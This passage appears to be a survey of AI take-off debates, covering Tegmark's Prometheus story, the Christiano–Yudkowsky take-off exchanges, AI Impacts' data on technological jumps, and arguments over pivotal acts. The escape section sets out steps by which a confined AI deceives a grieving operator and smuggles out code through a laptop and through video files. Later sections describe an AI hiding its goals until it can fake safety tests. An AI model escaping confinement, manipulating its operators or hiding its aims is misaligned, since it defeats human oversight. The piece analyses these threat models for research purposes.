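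The secrecy that protects the team from thieves also prevents outsiders from checking what it wants. Tegmark supposes in his fourth chapter that the chief executive had aims like Hitler's or Stalin's all along and hid them until he had enough power. He could then make everyone wear a bracelet that reports their location and conversations and injects a lethal toxin if they try to remove it. An automated system would carry out a massacre that human police might refuse to. A chief executive who didn't care about elections could take control faster by releasing a slow-acting pathogen and supplying the antidote only through the bracelet.

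In another version, armed federal agents arrest the Omegas and seize Prometheus for the government. The raiders could also be foreign agents or a competitor in disguise. Tegmark thought it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance even in 2017. The team therefore has no safe choice. If it reveals its work early, a government may take over the decision. Hiding risks the same outcome later, when Prometheus is far more powerful.

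Any rival that trusts itself more than it trusts the Omegas could give the same reason for going first, so that reason can't settle who should have the machine. Tegmark now rejects the race altogether. In a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he argued that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them", because the smarter species tends to dominate. He called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the method the Omegas start with.

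### How Prometheus could escape

Tegmark considers it "highly likely" that Prometheus would escape, even if it shared the team's goals. He compares a Prometheus whose goal is to help humanity flourish as quickly as possible to the last adult on Earth, locked in a cell by small children who want help. The children must learn to read before they can follow written instructions, and they forbid anything that might let the adult out. An adult who cared about them would still have good reason to escape. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, by contrast, the AI's goals conflict with those of its developers.

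One of Tegmark's escape stories goes like this:

1. Prometheus learns to tell the operators apart by how they type, and identifies one on the night shift, Steve, whose wife has recently died.
2. It shows him a simulation of her, based on her videos and writing, and refines it by watching his reactions once he agrees to turn on a camera.
3. The simulated wife asks him to connect her old laptop so that she can recover her memories. This seems safe, because the laptop is offline and the building blocks radio signals.
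4. The laptop has had no security updates since she died. Prometheus breaks into it within seconds and hides software on it.
5. Steve takes it home and turns off his own wireless network, but the software gets out through a neighbour's. It takes over computers around the world, which attack the team's gateway computer from outside.

The team could block this route by requiring two operators at all times and allowing only typed messages. Tegmark then considers the films, which the team chose because they seemed harmless. A video file can contain more data than the player has set aside space for, and the excess can overwrite part of the player's program. If Prometheus used an old flaw that affects only outdated players, the team might watch the film and notice nothing. The attack would need to work on only one customer. Prometheus could also hide a puzzle in a film and offer prize money to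 a viewer who extracted a program from the file and ran it.

Steve's story is weak evidence, because Tegmark invented both the attack and the defences that fail to stop it. The video file is a better argument, because flaws of this kind are common in real media players. The team's choice of films depends on a distinction between data and programs, which these flaws undermine. Real developers did not attempt confinement this strict. *The Case for Halting AI Development*, a summary of a 2023 podcast with Tegmark, recounts his complaint that they were teaching AI systems to write code and giving the most advanced ones internet access.

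Two of the book's twelve possible aftermaths show how this choice could end. In one, people keep a superintelligence confined and use it for whatever they like, good or bad. In the other, the Omegas work out how to give Prometheus the goal of a flourishing human society and hand over control, and it governs as a benevolent dictator.

### Which steps need a sudden jump

Only the first day of the story requires a sudden jump in capability. After that, Prometheus has to be far better than anyone else's AI, however it became so. A company that had secretly improved its AI gradually over years could sell the same piecework and films.

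| Step | Time after launch | Needs a sudden jump? | Hidden lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten versions of Prometheus | less than a day | yes | hardly any |
| Piecework at $1 million a day | about two days | no | days |
| Films at $100 million a day | three months | no | months |
| Better hardware | within two years | no | up to two years |
| Trusted news channels | about two years | no | about two years |
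| Elections and world rule | many years | no | many years |

The Omegas have no rival in the story, and Tegmark acknowledges how much damage one would do. A rival six months behind would make its own jump while the Omegas were still mainly a film company. The team's profits also depend on a monopoly. If two companies could do the piecework, each would undercut the other until the price barely covered the computing. If the team earned $1.05 for each dollar it spent, its money would take almost five days to double instead of eight hours.

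Every safeguard therefore increases the lead the team needs over its competitors. Tegmark mentions that a free Prometheus would give other people less time to thwart its plans. For the same reason, a team with a close competitor would be tempted to loosen its machine's confinement, as the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cut their precautions.

Hanson reviewed the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* and objected that it assumed the team's lead. A team that found a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead, but that is little evidence that such a way exists, or that one small team would find it and keep it secret. The closest precedent he could think of was when humans gained general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, and they then took roughly a million years to become dominant. He also pointed out that people mostly learn particular skills and transfer them badly, whereas Prometheus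 first becomes good at AI design and then picks up everything else.

Hanson was less fair when he described Prometheus as succeeding without vast amounts of hardware. Tegmark gives the team what Bostrom called a hardware overhang, and a large stock of data that Prometheus can use once it is clever enough. But the hardware and data do little to explain the monopoly, since other companies could also buy computers and copy the web.

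Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, likewise complains that Tegmark pays no attention to the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence. He adds that many researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without physically interacting with it. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, which makes this doubt less convincing.

Tegmark did not present the story as a forecast. He started with the fastest and most dramatic cases because he couldn't show that they were extremely unlikely, and because precautions would have to be taken beforehand. He wrote that "we simply don't know yet" whether the take-off would be fast or whether a single power would end up in control. Like Bostrom, he thought a slow take-off would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

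But he was not confident that a balance between several superintelligences would last. In a passage that *Tegmark's Book of Foom* quotes, he suggests that the owner of the strongest one might be tempted to strike first. A single superintelligence could also have trouble staying united. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, and for a small AI doing a billion operations a second, that wait would be like four months for a person. A central mind could not supervise its parts closely, so it would have to give them goals that kept them working together.

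The same chapter gives a reason why the take-off might start more slowly. Suppose the first AGI costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work. The machine would make headlines, but its owners would still pay people to improve it, because people would be much cheaper. The AI would take over its own improvement only when its cost fell well below a programmer's wage. If the cost dropped tenfold every year, it would take four years to reach $100 an hour, and by then everyone would know that AGI was possible. The Omegas skip these years because Prometheus is already cheap to run when they switch it on.

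## 2018 to 2021: The case for continuous progress, and Yudkowsky's replies

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that people would probably have notice of AGI even if the first one was cheap to run. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over his essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, section by section. Its basic argument has two steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
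2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, and would bring almost as much growth and military power.

Christiano supported the second step with an argument about investment. If a developer can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier $5 billion would probably have bought an AI that could merely transform it, and the buyer would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors have strong reason to pursue those profits, so whoever trains the stronger AI will find rivals already using the weaker one.

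Christiano called this a slow take-off, although he expected AI to have large effects earlier, relative to the arrival of superintelligence, than Yudkowsky did. He did not mean that AI would arrive late or change little.

### The doubling test

Christiano counted a take-off as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, a single year of doubling would be enough to pass the test. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year (1.19^4 is about 2). Christiano put recent growth at 3 to 4 per cent, which doubles output in about 20 years.

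Three hypothetical paths illustrate the dividing line. Each begins after a long period of ordinary growth and ends with a year in which output doubles.

| Growth in the four years before the doubling year | Total rise over those years | Take-off |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, 3.5%, 3.5%, 3.5% | 15% | fast |
| 4%, 5%, 10%, 30% | 56% | fast |
| 8%, 15%, 25%, 40% | 117% | slow |

The second path counts as fast even though growth passes through 10 and 30 per cent, which every government would notice. A fast take-off in Christiano's sense can therefore come with a year or two of obvious warning, and it need not look much like the single-system scenario.

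Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for the same pattern over longer periods. In one case that nearly fit, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. However, output had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later doubling was recovery.

Christiano was not certain that the take-off would be slow. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he put the chance of a hard take-off at 30 per cent.

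### How often technologies jump

On the day Christiano published his essay, Katja Grace of AI Impacts posted a similar collection of arguments, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace 2018). Grace thought a small group could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, but would be less likely to do so than with one. The frequency of such jumps in other technologies therefore matters a good deal.

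AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) tried to measure sudden jumps in technological progress. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and then for measures with enough historical data. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend had been clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new level. By 2018 AI Impacts had verified about five jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had looked at 38 trends and found 15 events that caused robust jumps of that size, ten of which were worth more than a century of earlier progress.

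| Event | Measure | Size in years | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 | start of a burst of pyramid building |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | a cable replaced ships |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1850s | size of ships | about 400 | one engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | a lasting cable, after the first failed |
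| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 | a weapon meant to frighten a city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 | aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 | a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | a new source of energy and a huge budget |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | rockets gained enough range |
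| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 | a new class of materials |

Another 48 events caused jumps of more than ten years in trends too noisy or sparse for the jump to be clear. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. About 14 per cent of all progress in the 38 trends came in large robust jumps. This is probably too high a base rate for AI, because the researchers had deliberately looked for technologies that jumped, as AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged.

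However, AI advances so fast that a jump of two or three years' progress could put one developer far ahead, and the rarity of century-sized jumps is weak evidence about jumps that small. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years, but two trends are a small sample and the image data covered only three years.

Most of the ten events also did not give anyone much power. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace found that jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Only nuclear weapons clearly changed the balance of power between states, though they may not have made explosions cheaper.

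Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aircraft gained speed and range year by year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships on the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who followed the range of aircraft could have seen the jump coming. An AI could cross a similar threshold if it needed one more skill before all its others became useful.

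Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds for AI, developers who see one jump should expect rapid progress to continue, although Grace called the finding a quick observation that needed checking.

### Reasons to expect a jump near AGI

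AI Impacts collected eleven arguments for expecting a jump in AI even if jumps are rare in general. It found none of them convincing but considered the question open.

One argument for a sudden take-off is that intelligence might rest on a single simple algorithm, which someone could find in one step. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. This makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule one out, since nobody knows how simple intelligence is. The argument matters most for the single-system scenario, because one team could keep a simple idea secret. But researchers may already have the algorithm in today's deep learning. In that case they mainly need more hardware, which usually comes gradually.

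More hardware could itself cause a jump if extra computing power brings outsized gains, as humans' larger brains suggest. But developers would probably have bought that hardware already, just as they would probably have used Bostrom's reserves of easy gains, unless a new algorithm suddenly made the hardware more useful.

A third argument concerns thresholds, like the range at which a boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts imagined guns that become a hundred times more useful when their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, so the price would rise too, and value for money would hardly jump. This is a good reply about economic value but a weaker one about power, because a state with the only nuclear weapons has the same advantage over its rivals however much it paid for them.

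An AI might also overtake people suddenly because its skills are uneven. By the time its weakest skill matches a human's, the rest may be far better. AI Impacts replied that people and machines can share a job in the meantime, as when a driver uses computer navigation. But the person still works at human speed, and an AI that does research and has to wait for people gets most of the benefit of its own speed only when the work is almost fully automated. Christiano expected people to be adding only modestly to output by then, so removing them would not change it dramatically. That is plausible if developers can rearrange the work around the machine, but less so if every project still includes one slow human task.

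Two other arguments are weak. Machines do not surpass people at a single threshold, because people differ widely in skill and machines overtake them at different times in different tasks. A new kind of technology can immediately score highly on some measure, as the first aeroplane did on width at 40 feet, but AI Impacts could think of no important measure on which this had happened. Something important would usually show up in a broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

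### Garfinkel and Adamczewski on the classic picture

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued around 2020 that the classic picture combines two claims. One is that AGI arrives suddenly, in a world that earlier AI has barely changed. The other is that AI then improves explosively, however AGI arrives. Neither claim implies the other. AI could take over one kind of work after another for twenty years and then improve explosively. Or AGI could arrive suddenly, but further progress could be as hard for it as it was for its makers.

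Garfinkel was especially doubtful about the first claim, the "brain in a box" picture, in which developers have only narrow tools until one day they have a single machine with the whole range of human abilities. He thought the classic arguments gave little reason to expect this over a gradual alternative, in which many systems slowly become more general and AGI does not arrive on any particular day. The alternative also weakens the usual story of self-improvement, because AI research consists of many tasks. If AI automates most of them first, the feedback will have been building for years before any one system can do them all.

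*Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, a later defence of the sudden take-off scenario, replies that smooth progress needs an explanation too, because something that is slow to remove must be holding progress back. A sceptic can say of any one ingredient that developers will have used it up by then and will be waiting for something else, but cannot say this of every ingredient at once. The reply is fair, though factories, experiments and a long list of small software problems could each be the slow part.

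Tom Adamczewski, also at the institute, examined in 2019 which conclusions in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depend on a sudden jump. He named three:

- A single winner. Under gradual progress, the leading AI's rivals would be close behind.
- The failure of trial and error. If capability rises gradually, developers can see what goes wrong in weaker systems and correct it before the stakes become extreme.
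- The treacherous turn. Before any AI could deceive its developers successfully, less capable ones would presumably try and get caught, or fail to hide their goals at all.

He was right that Bostrom's argument for a probable catastrophe depends on the jump in all three places. But gradual progress would not necessarily prevent these outcomes. Developers might see a fault and be unable to fix it, and some analysts think a decisive lead is possible without a jump. Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Grace still worried about misaligned AI even if progress was gradual, but he found that writers had worked out the arguments for this worry in much less detail than Bostrom had worked out his.

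### Precursors that change nothing

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay in September 2021. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, perhaps by only a few hours, but denied that it would have nearly as much effect as its successor. He pointed out that Fermi's nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that "flew but 80% slower". Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. In each case a small improvement in design made the difference between failure and success.

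These examples show that a smooth improvement can cause an abrupt change in what a machine does. They are weaker evidence about how soon that change affects the world. The Chicago nuclear pile produced about half a watt on its first run in December 1942, and the first bomb came more than two and a half years later. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, and Grace calculates that even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to expect a working prototype to change the world quickly, and his reason is self-improvement.

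Yudkowsky made a better argument about deception, which also answers Adamczewski's point about the treacherous turn. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators will still expect them to catch it, so it won't act against their wishes until it is sure it can hide everything. Its behaviour may therefore change all at once even if its ability to hide improves smoothly. Until then, its operators will probably be pleased with it. This assumes that a weaker AI judges its own abilities well. One that overestimated them would act too early and give the warning that Adamczewski expected.

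### Chimpanzees, humans and cheetahs

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence was again the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. It selects for reproduction, which improves steadily, while other abilities can change quickly as a by-product. Developers do select for usefulness, he argued, so they should find useful AIs at every level on the way to AGI.

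Yudkowsky agreed that evolution and AI research differ, but thought Christiano was using the difference to dismiss the evidence. He argued that natural selection added fairly few genes to an ape that was good at ape-like things, and the result was a creature that could eventually build nuclear reactors. A small change in design can therefore greatly increase generality. AI developers might find the same kind of change before their less general systems had spread through the economy.

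Human evolution shows that such a step exists, though it doesn't show that AI developers will reach it in one jump. Christiano's explanation shows why they might get there gradually, but he had no direct evidence that they would.

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November. Christiano granted that the way humans left every other species behind looked more like Yudkowsky's account of AI than his own. But he pointed out that humans' nearest competitors were tens of millions of years behind, whereas companies can copy one another, raise large sums and hire each other's staff.

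Yudkowsky used the analogy of an investor who owned cheetahs and wanted them to run faster. The investor might envy falcons, but would see no reason to copy humans, who were slower than cheetahs until they had enough intelligence and technology to make fast vehicles. In the same way, companies with profitable AI products might ignore the research that leads to AGI, because for a long time that research would lead to worse products. Christiano objected that general intelligence is useful much earlier than that. Humans could breed faster animals long before they could build a car, and an early AGI could help engineers design better robots long before it was a good robot itself. The analogy therefore depends on whether half-finished general intelligence is useful to people doing ordinary work.

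### Output that stays on trend until the end

The doubling test made little sense to Yudkowsky. He expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, without a period of spectacular growth first. He thought regulation and slow adoption would hold growth back. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and nearly all the remaining time went on approval. AI that could build houses cheaply would not help where the law prevented building. The company that ended the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but approval would still be a few years away.

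Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and that every country was unlikely to obstruct all of them. His argument is the stronger one when applied to the whole world over a decade. But his test requires output to double in four years, and slow adoption could easily prevent that even if AI progress were perfectly smooth. The test would then fail because economies change slowly, and its failure would not be evidence of a jump in AI.

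They also disagreed about how to describe self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. At some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. The pace might double again six months later, and again three months after that. He asked why AI should first overtake human researchers when it could already double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it was about as fast as they were.

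Suppose that human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year and AI adds 1, and that AI's contribution doubles every year. Total annual progress is then 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132, 164 and 228 units. AI overtakes people in the eighth year, when total progress is 39 per cent faster than the year before. AI's contribution grows smoothly, but the total rises by less than 8 per cent over the first four years, so an observer could easily miss what was coming.

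Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to draw such a curve. He also repeated his argument that a feedback loop behaves very differently on either side of the point where each improvement leads to exactly one more. Christiano's picture allows for an explosion, since his doubling times of twelve, six and three months would add up to less than two years if they kept halving. He expected years in which everyone could see AI getting more useful, followed by a very fast last stretch.

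### AGI from the mainstream or from a corner

Yudkowsky thought much of the disagreement was about secrets, meaning valuable ideas that most people in a field have missed. The Wright brothers spent a tiny share of the world's transport budget, and a small team at the company DeepMind built a program that beat the best Go players while others spent billions on other kinds of software. An AGI might likewise come from an odd prototype at the edge of a huge industry.

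Christiano thought the jump in Go had come from replacing lone programmers with a large laboratory, and that it amounted to a few years of progress. He expected such jumps to disappear as spending rose. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and expected this to reach trillions by the time AI was close to transforming the economy. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

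A paper from the autumn of 2021 reported that a system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames and scored about 2.7 times as high, on average, as the best earlier system. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky suggested that this contradicted smooth progress, if the claims held up. Christiano thought that the amount of data required had probably fallen by factors of about four, two and four in successive years, so another fourfold improvement was unremarkable, and that few people had worked on the problem anyway. He agreed that his whole view depended on AGI coming from a field with more people working on it than language models had in 2021. A large and valuable AI application from a field with few people working on it would be serious evidence against his view.

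This makes Christiano's view testable in principle, but most of the evidence then available could not count against it. Any jump in a small field was consistent with his view, and in 2021 nearly all of AI was a small field by his standard. Yudkowsky's view was even harder to test, because he expected the future to be mostly unpredictable until the end.

### What they could bet on

Christiano wanted bets on almost anything, so that neither of them could claim afterwards to have foreseen events. Most of their attempts failed.

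| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will world output grow 10% in a year before AI ends the world? | very likely | hard to achieve, but possible | Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended |
| How will income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, develop? | below $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | it could stagnate or leap | no agreed way to score a smooth curve against anything else |
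| Will AI attract trillions in investment before AGI? | yes | almost ruled out | they looked for something that would come sooner |
| Will an AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | below 8% | above 16% | the one bet they agreed on |

Under the rules Christiano set out in 2022, a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to his own, because Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano 8 per cent. Without a gold, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of only about 1.1 (92 ÷ 84). Christiano added that a gold might raise his probability of a hard take-off from 30 to 50 per cent.

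Yudkowsky won. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reported that an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. The model solved five of the six problems but not the last and hardest, and Christiano had said that he would change his mind somewhat less in that case.

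The bet was a better test of how soon AI would do hard mathematics than of whether progress jumps. Christiano had warned that few people had invested in automated proof, so a surprise there would reveal little about crowded and profitable fields. He also thought that many people working in deep learning would have put the chance above Yudkowsky's 16 per cent, and that most of them had no particular belief in a sudden take-off.

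## 2022: Whether the first developer should stop all others

Even if the first developer to build AGI makes it safe, others will soon build their own, and any of them may get it wrong. Suppose that each developer has a 90 per cent chance of building a safe AGI, that these chances are independent, and that one unsafe AGI is enough for a catastrophe. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is then 59 per cent with five developers and 12 per cent with twenty. Yudkowsky concluded that whoever has AGI first must use it to stop the rest.

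### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls such an intervention a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until late 2021 "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, but it now refers only to events that resolve the danger from AI or make a good outcome far more likely.

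The definition is deliberately strict because almost any useful work might help a little with AI risk, through economic growth or friendlier relations between countries, and researchers could use such arguments to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Curing cancer would be an enormous benefit, but AI developers would carry on as before. According to the entry, they would also carry on as before if someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

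Preventing any hostile superintelligence from arising, even temporarily, would count as a pivotal act. So would running software copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but each calendar day would give them about 27 years to work on it.

Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Dealing continues until an ace comes up, either red (a good outcome) or black (a catastrophe). A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

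A contributor to *Pivotal acts means something specific* objected that the strict definition puts an artificial gap between kinds of action and encourages people to think of heroic ones, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. Small steps can add up. If eighty separate measures each removed a fiftieth of the remaining risk, a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe would fall to about 10 per cent, although none of the eighty would count as pivotal. The strict definition is a good defence against weak excuses, but it doesn't prove that a large effect requires one large act.

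### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Several of them form an argument about pivotal acts. The table shows which of its steps depend on the single-system scenario.

| Step | Needs one developer far ahead? | Needs a sudden jump? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals can build dangerous AGI soon after the first developer | no | no |
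| 2. The first developer must stop them while it still can | yes | no, though a jump would help |
| 3. An AI strong enough to do this is strong enough to kill everyone | no | no |
| 4. Its alignment has to work on the first critical try | no | no |
| 5. Experience with weaker AI will not carry over well enough | no | mostly |

The first step in the argument is that time is limited. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could do so too. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build AGI. He thought that if the strongest developers all held back, they would only postpone this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

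The argument that the first developer should stop all others assumes that its lead will not last, so it has to use the lead quickly. To stop every rival, it needs something close to a decisive strategic advantage. If five developers reached AGI in the same month, none of them could shut down the other four without a fight.

Yudkowsky argued for the third step by considering what a weaker AI could do. A sponge is safe, he wrote, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. If people could stop all AGI projects on their own, they could do it now. An AI that makes this possible must therefore find plans that people could not have found, and people will not be able to foresee everything such a plan would do. He concluded that "there are no pivotal weak acts". His usual example of a pivotal act was disabling the world's AI chips, which he did not advocate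 but used as a slight overestimate of the power required.

Paul Christiano replied within days in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He pointed out that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This is a good reason to expect AI to help with alignment research, where people can test ideas on small systems first. It gives less reason to trust a plan to disable rivals worldwide, which nobody can test beforehand.

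Christiano also rejected the search for a single act. He thought safe AI could lower the risk in several ways at once, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unsafe AI might exploit to grow explosively. The poorly defended computers in *Hard Takeoff* are one such opportunity.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky used "the first critical try" to mean the first time that anyone runs an AI capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong. Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again. He thought that people would work out how to align AGI within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, but once an AI can kill everyone, a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

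Christiano agreed with this. The step also holds if progress is gradual, because some AI must still be the first that could take over. But he accused Yudkowsky of treating "you have to get it right the first time" as if it meant "you can't learn anything beforehand". The accusation is not quite fair, because *AGI Ruin* states that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. The two disagree about how much of that information will still apply to the first system that could take over.

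Yudkowsky expected much of the safety work done on weaker systems to fail on more capable ones. Some problems, such as the deception in Bostrom's treacherous turn, appear only in capable systems. If deception is about the median problem in order of appearance, about half of all the problems will first appear after it. He also expected a rapid gain in capability to break many safeguards at the same time. He cited human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to have offspring, and this worked tolerably well until a short burst of technological progress gave them contraception.

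Christiano answered that existing training methods don't require a single large jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. He added that they can also study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can move on to later problems, but if they don't, those problems won't matter.

If the critical try uses a system only slightly better than the last one, developers' experience is probably a good guide, but after a large jump in capability it may be nearly useless. In April 2026 the pseudonymous writer lc observed in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* that the methods used to align GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, don't have to work on GPT-5.4, since each set of methods has to last only until the next model. The writer found no sign yet of the sharp gain Yudkowsky described.

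A commenter replied that the danger could rise abruptly even if capability did not. One model might pass every safety test honestly, and the next, only slightly more capable, might be the first that could fake its results and get away with it. Small steps therefore protect developers only if their tests still work at the step where deception would otherwise first succeed. Small steps do make it more likely that an earlier model will try to deceive its developers and fail.

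### Critch's case against planning to use force

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world could not safely let every project continue. He also agreed that an AI able to stop all the others could not be weak, but he thought this was a reason for no single developer to try to stop the others. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022) and an earlier essay, he argued that intending to shut down other projects by force does harm long before anyone acts on the intention.

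Staff move between companies, so competitors will probably hear of the plan. They will fear that the developer may attack their property or destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to reach AGI first. The developer also has to hire people willing to break into other companies' systems. Its executives would then have to wonder whether one of these employees might "slip out with a thumb drive" and use an AGI against them. When the AI is ready, everyone involved will feel pressure to use it before rivals can defend themselves.

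Such a plan also gives the developer a strong motive for secrecy, which keeps outsiders from checking whether its AI is safe. The plan raises what *Racing to the Precipice* calls the enmity between teams, which gives each team more reason to cut its precautions.

Critch's other argument was that a developer does not have to do everything itself. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI. He favoured having some means of disabling runaway AI in an emergency, but did not want AGI developers to plan and build it.

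Critch called his alternative a pivotal process, in which several states and companies would each carry out part of a change that no single institution imposed. His example was a far more secure internet, together with a network of devices that could shut down any hardware running a rogue AI. Different institutions would design the devices, build them and install them in different countries. He thought a piecemeal change would be safer and alarm people less, though he did not promise that it would succeed.

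Christiano added that the power needed to restrict everyone's computers would also be enough to dictate a new world order, and that states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated both how hard it would be for a company to take over the world secretly and how forcefully governments would respond. He thought ordinary political influence was more likely to succeed, even though a policy change on this scale would be historically unusual.

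### The replies

Yudkowsky asked Critch who would control the shutdown devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen a frightening example to be frank about how frightening any such act would be, even if a vaguer proposal sounded gentler. Another commenter doubted that the network would work at all, since a rogue AI could probably hack any system complex enough to recognise it.

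The reply shows that Critch's proposal still requires coercion, because any arrangement that reliably stops every unsafe project has to stop unwilling ones. It does not address his point about who should do the coercing. Several governments acting openly can check one another and change course, which a company with a secret plan and one untested AI cannot do. Yudkowsky had conceded in a 2021 discussion that he did not see the owners of the leading AI companies, or their governments, knowingly going along with a pivotal act.

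A better reply from defenders of pivotal acts was that careful developers who refuse to attempt one reduce their own chance of causing a disaster, but not necessarily the overall chance, because a careless developer may cause one instead. The strength of this argument depends on how much time is available. If governments had ten years between the first alarming AI and the first AGI, they could build much of what Critch described. If take-off lasted only months, they would hardly have started before the first developer had to decide whether to stop the others.

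### The dilemma in a slower take-off

The first developer would still face this choice in a slower take-off. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), assumed that developers build AGI that follows its owners' orders, and that it improves fairly slowly. The first AGI would then be too weak to disable its rivals cleanly. It would have to sabotage their projects by breaking into their software, and then watch everyone closely to prevent new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the AGI's owners might not dare to make it.

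If the first developer does nothing, more and more people get AGI that can improve itself. Herd thought that sooner or later one of them would order an AGI to hide, build up its strength and attack, and that whoever struck first would probably win. Decent owners would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the attacker would tend to be the most ruthless. He thought the world might survive with a handful of owners, though not indefinitely. If three owners each had a 2 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack within twenty years would be 70 per cent. With thirty owners, the chance would be 45 per cent in the first year.

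A commenter argued that it is contradictory to claim both that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard, because a pivotal act requires just such an attack, one that leaves the attacker in control. Herd answered that a pivotal act can be possible and still be very bloody, and that the same capabilities are less likely to serve a good purpose if good people put off using them.

His answer removes the strict contradiction but leaves doubt about the advantage of striking first. In a slow take-off, the other owners have AGIs of similar strength and strong reason to search for hidden factories and computers. If these searches usually succeed, the result might resemble the nuclear standoff, which Herd mentions as a partial counterexample and which has lasted so far, though with only nine nuclear powers.

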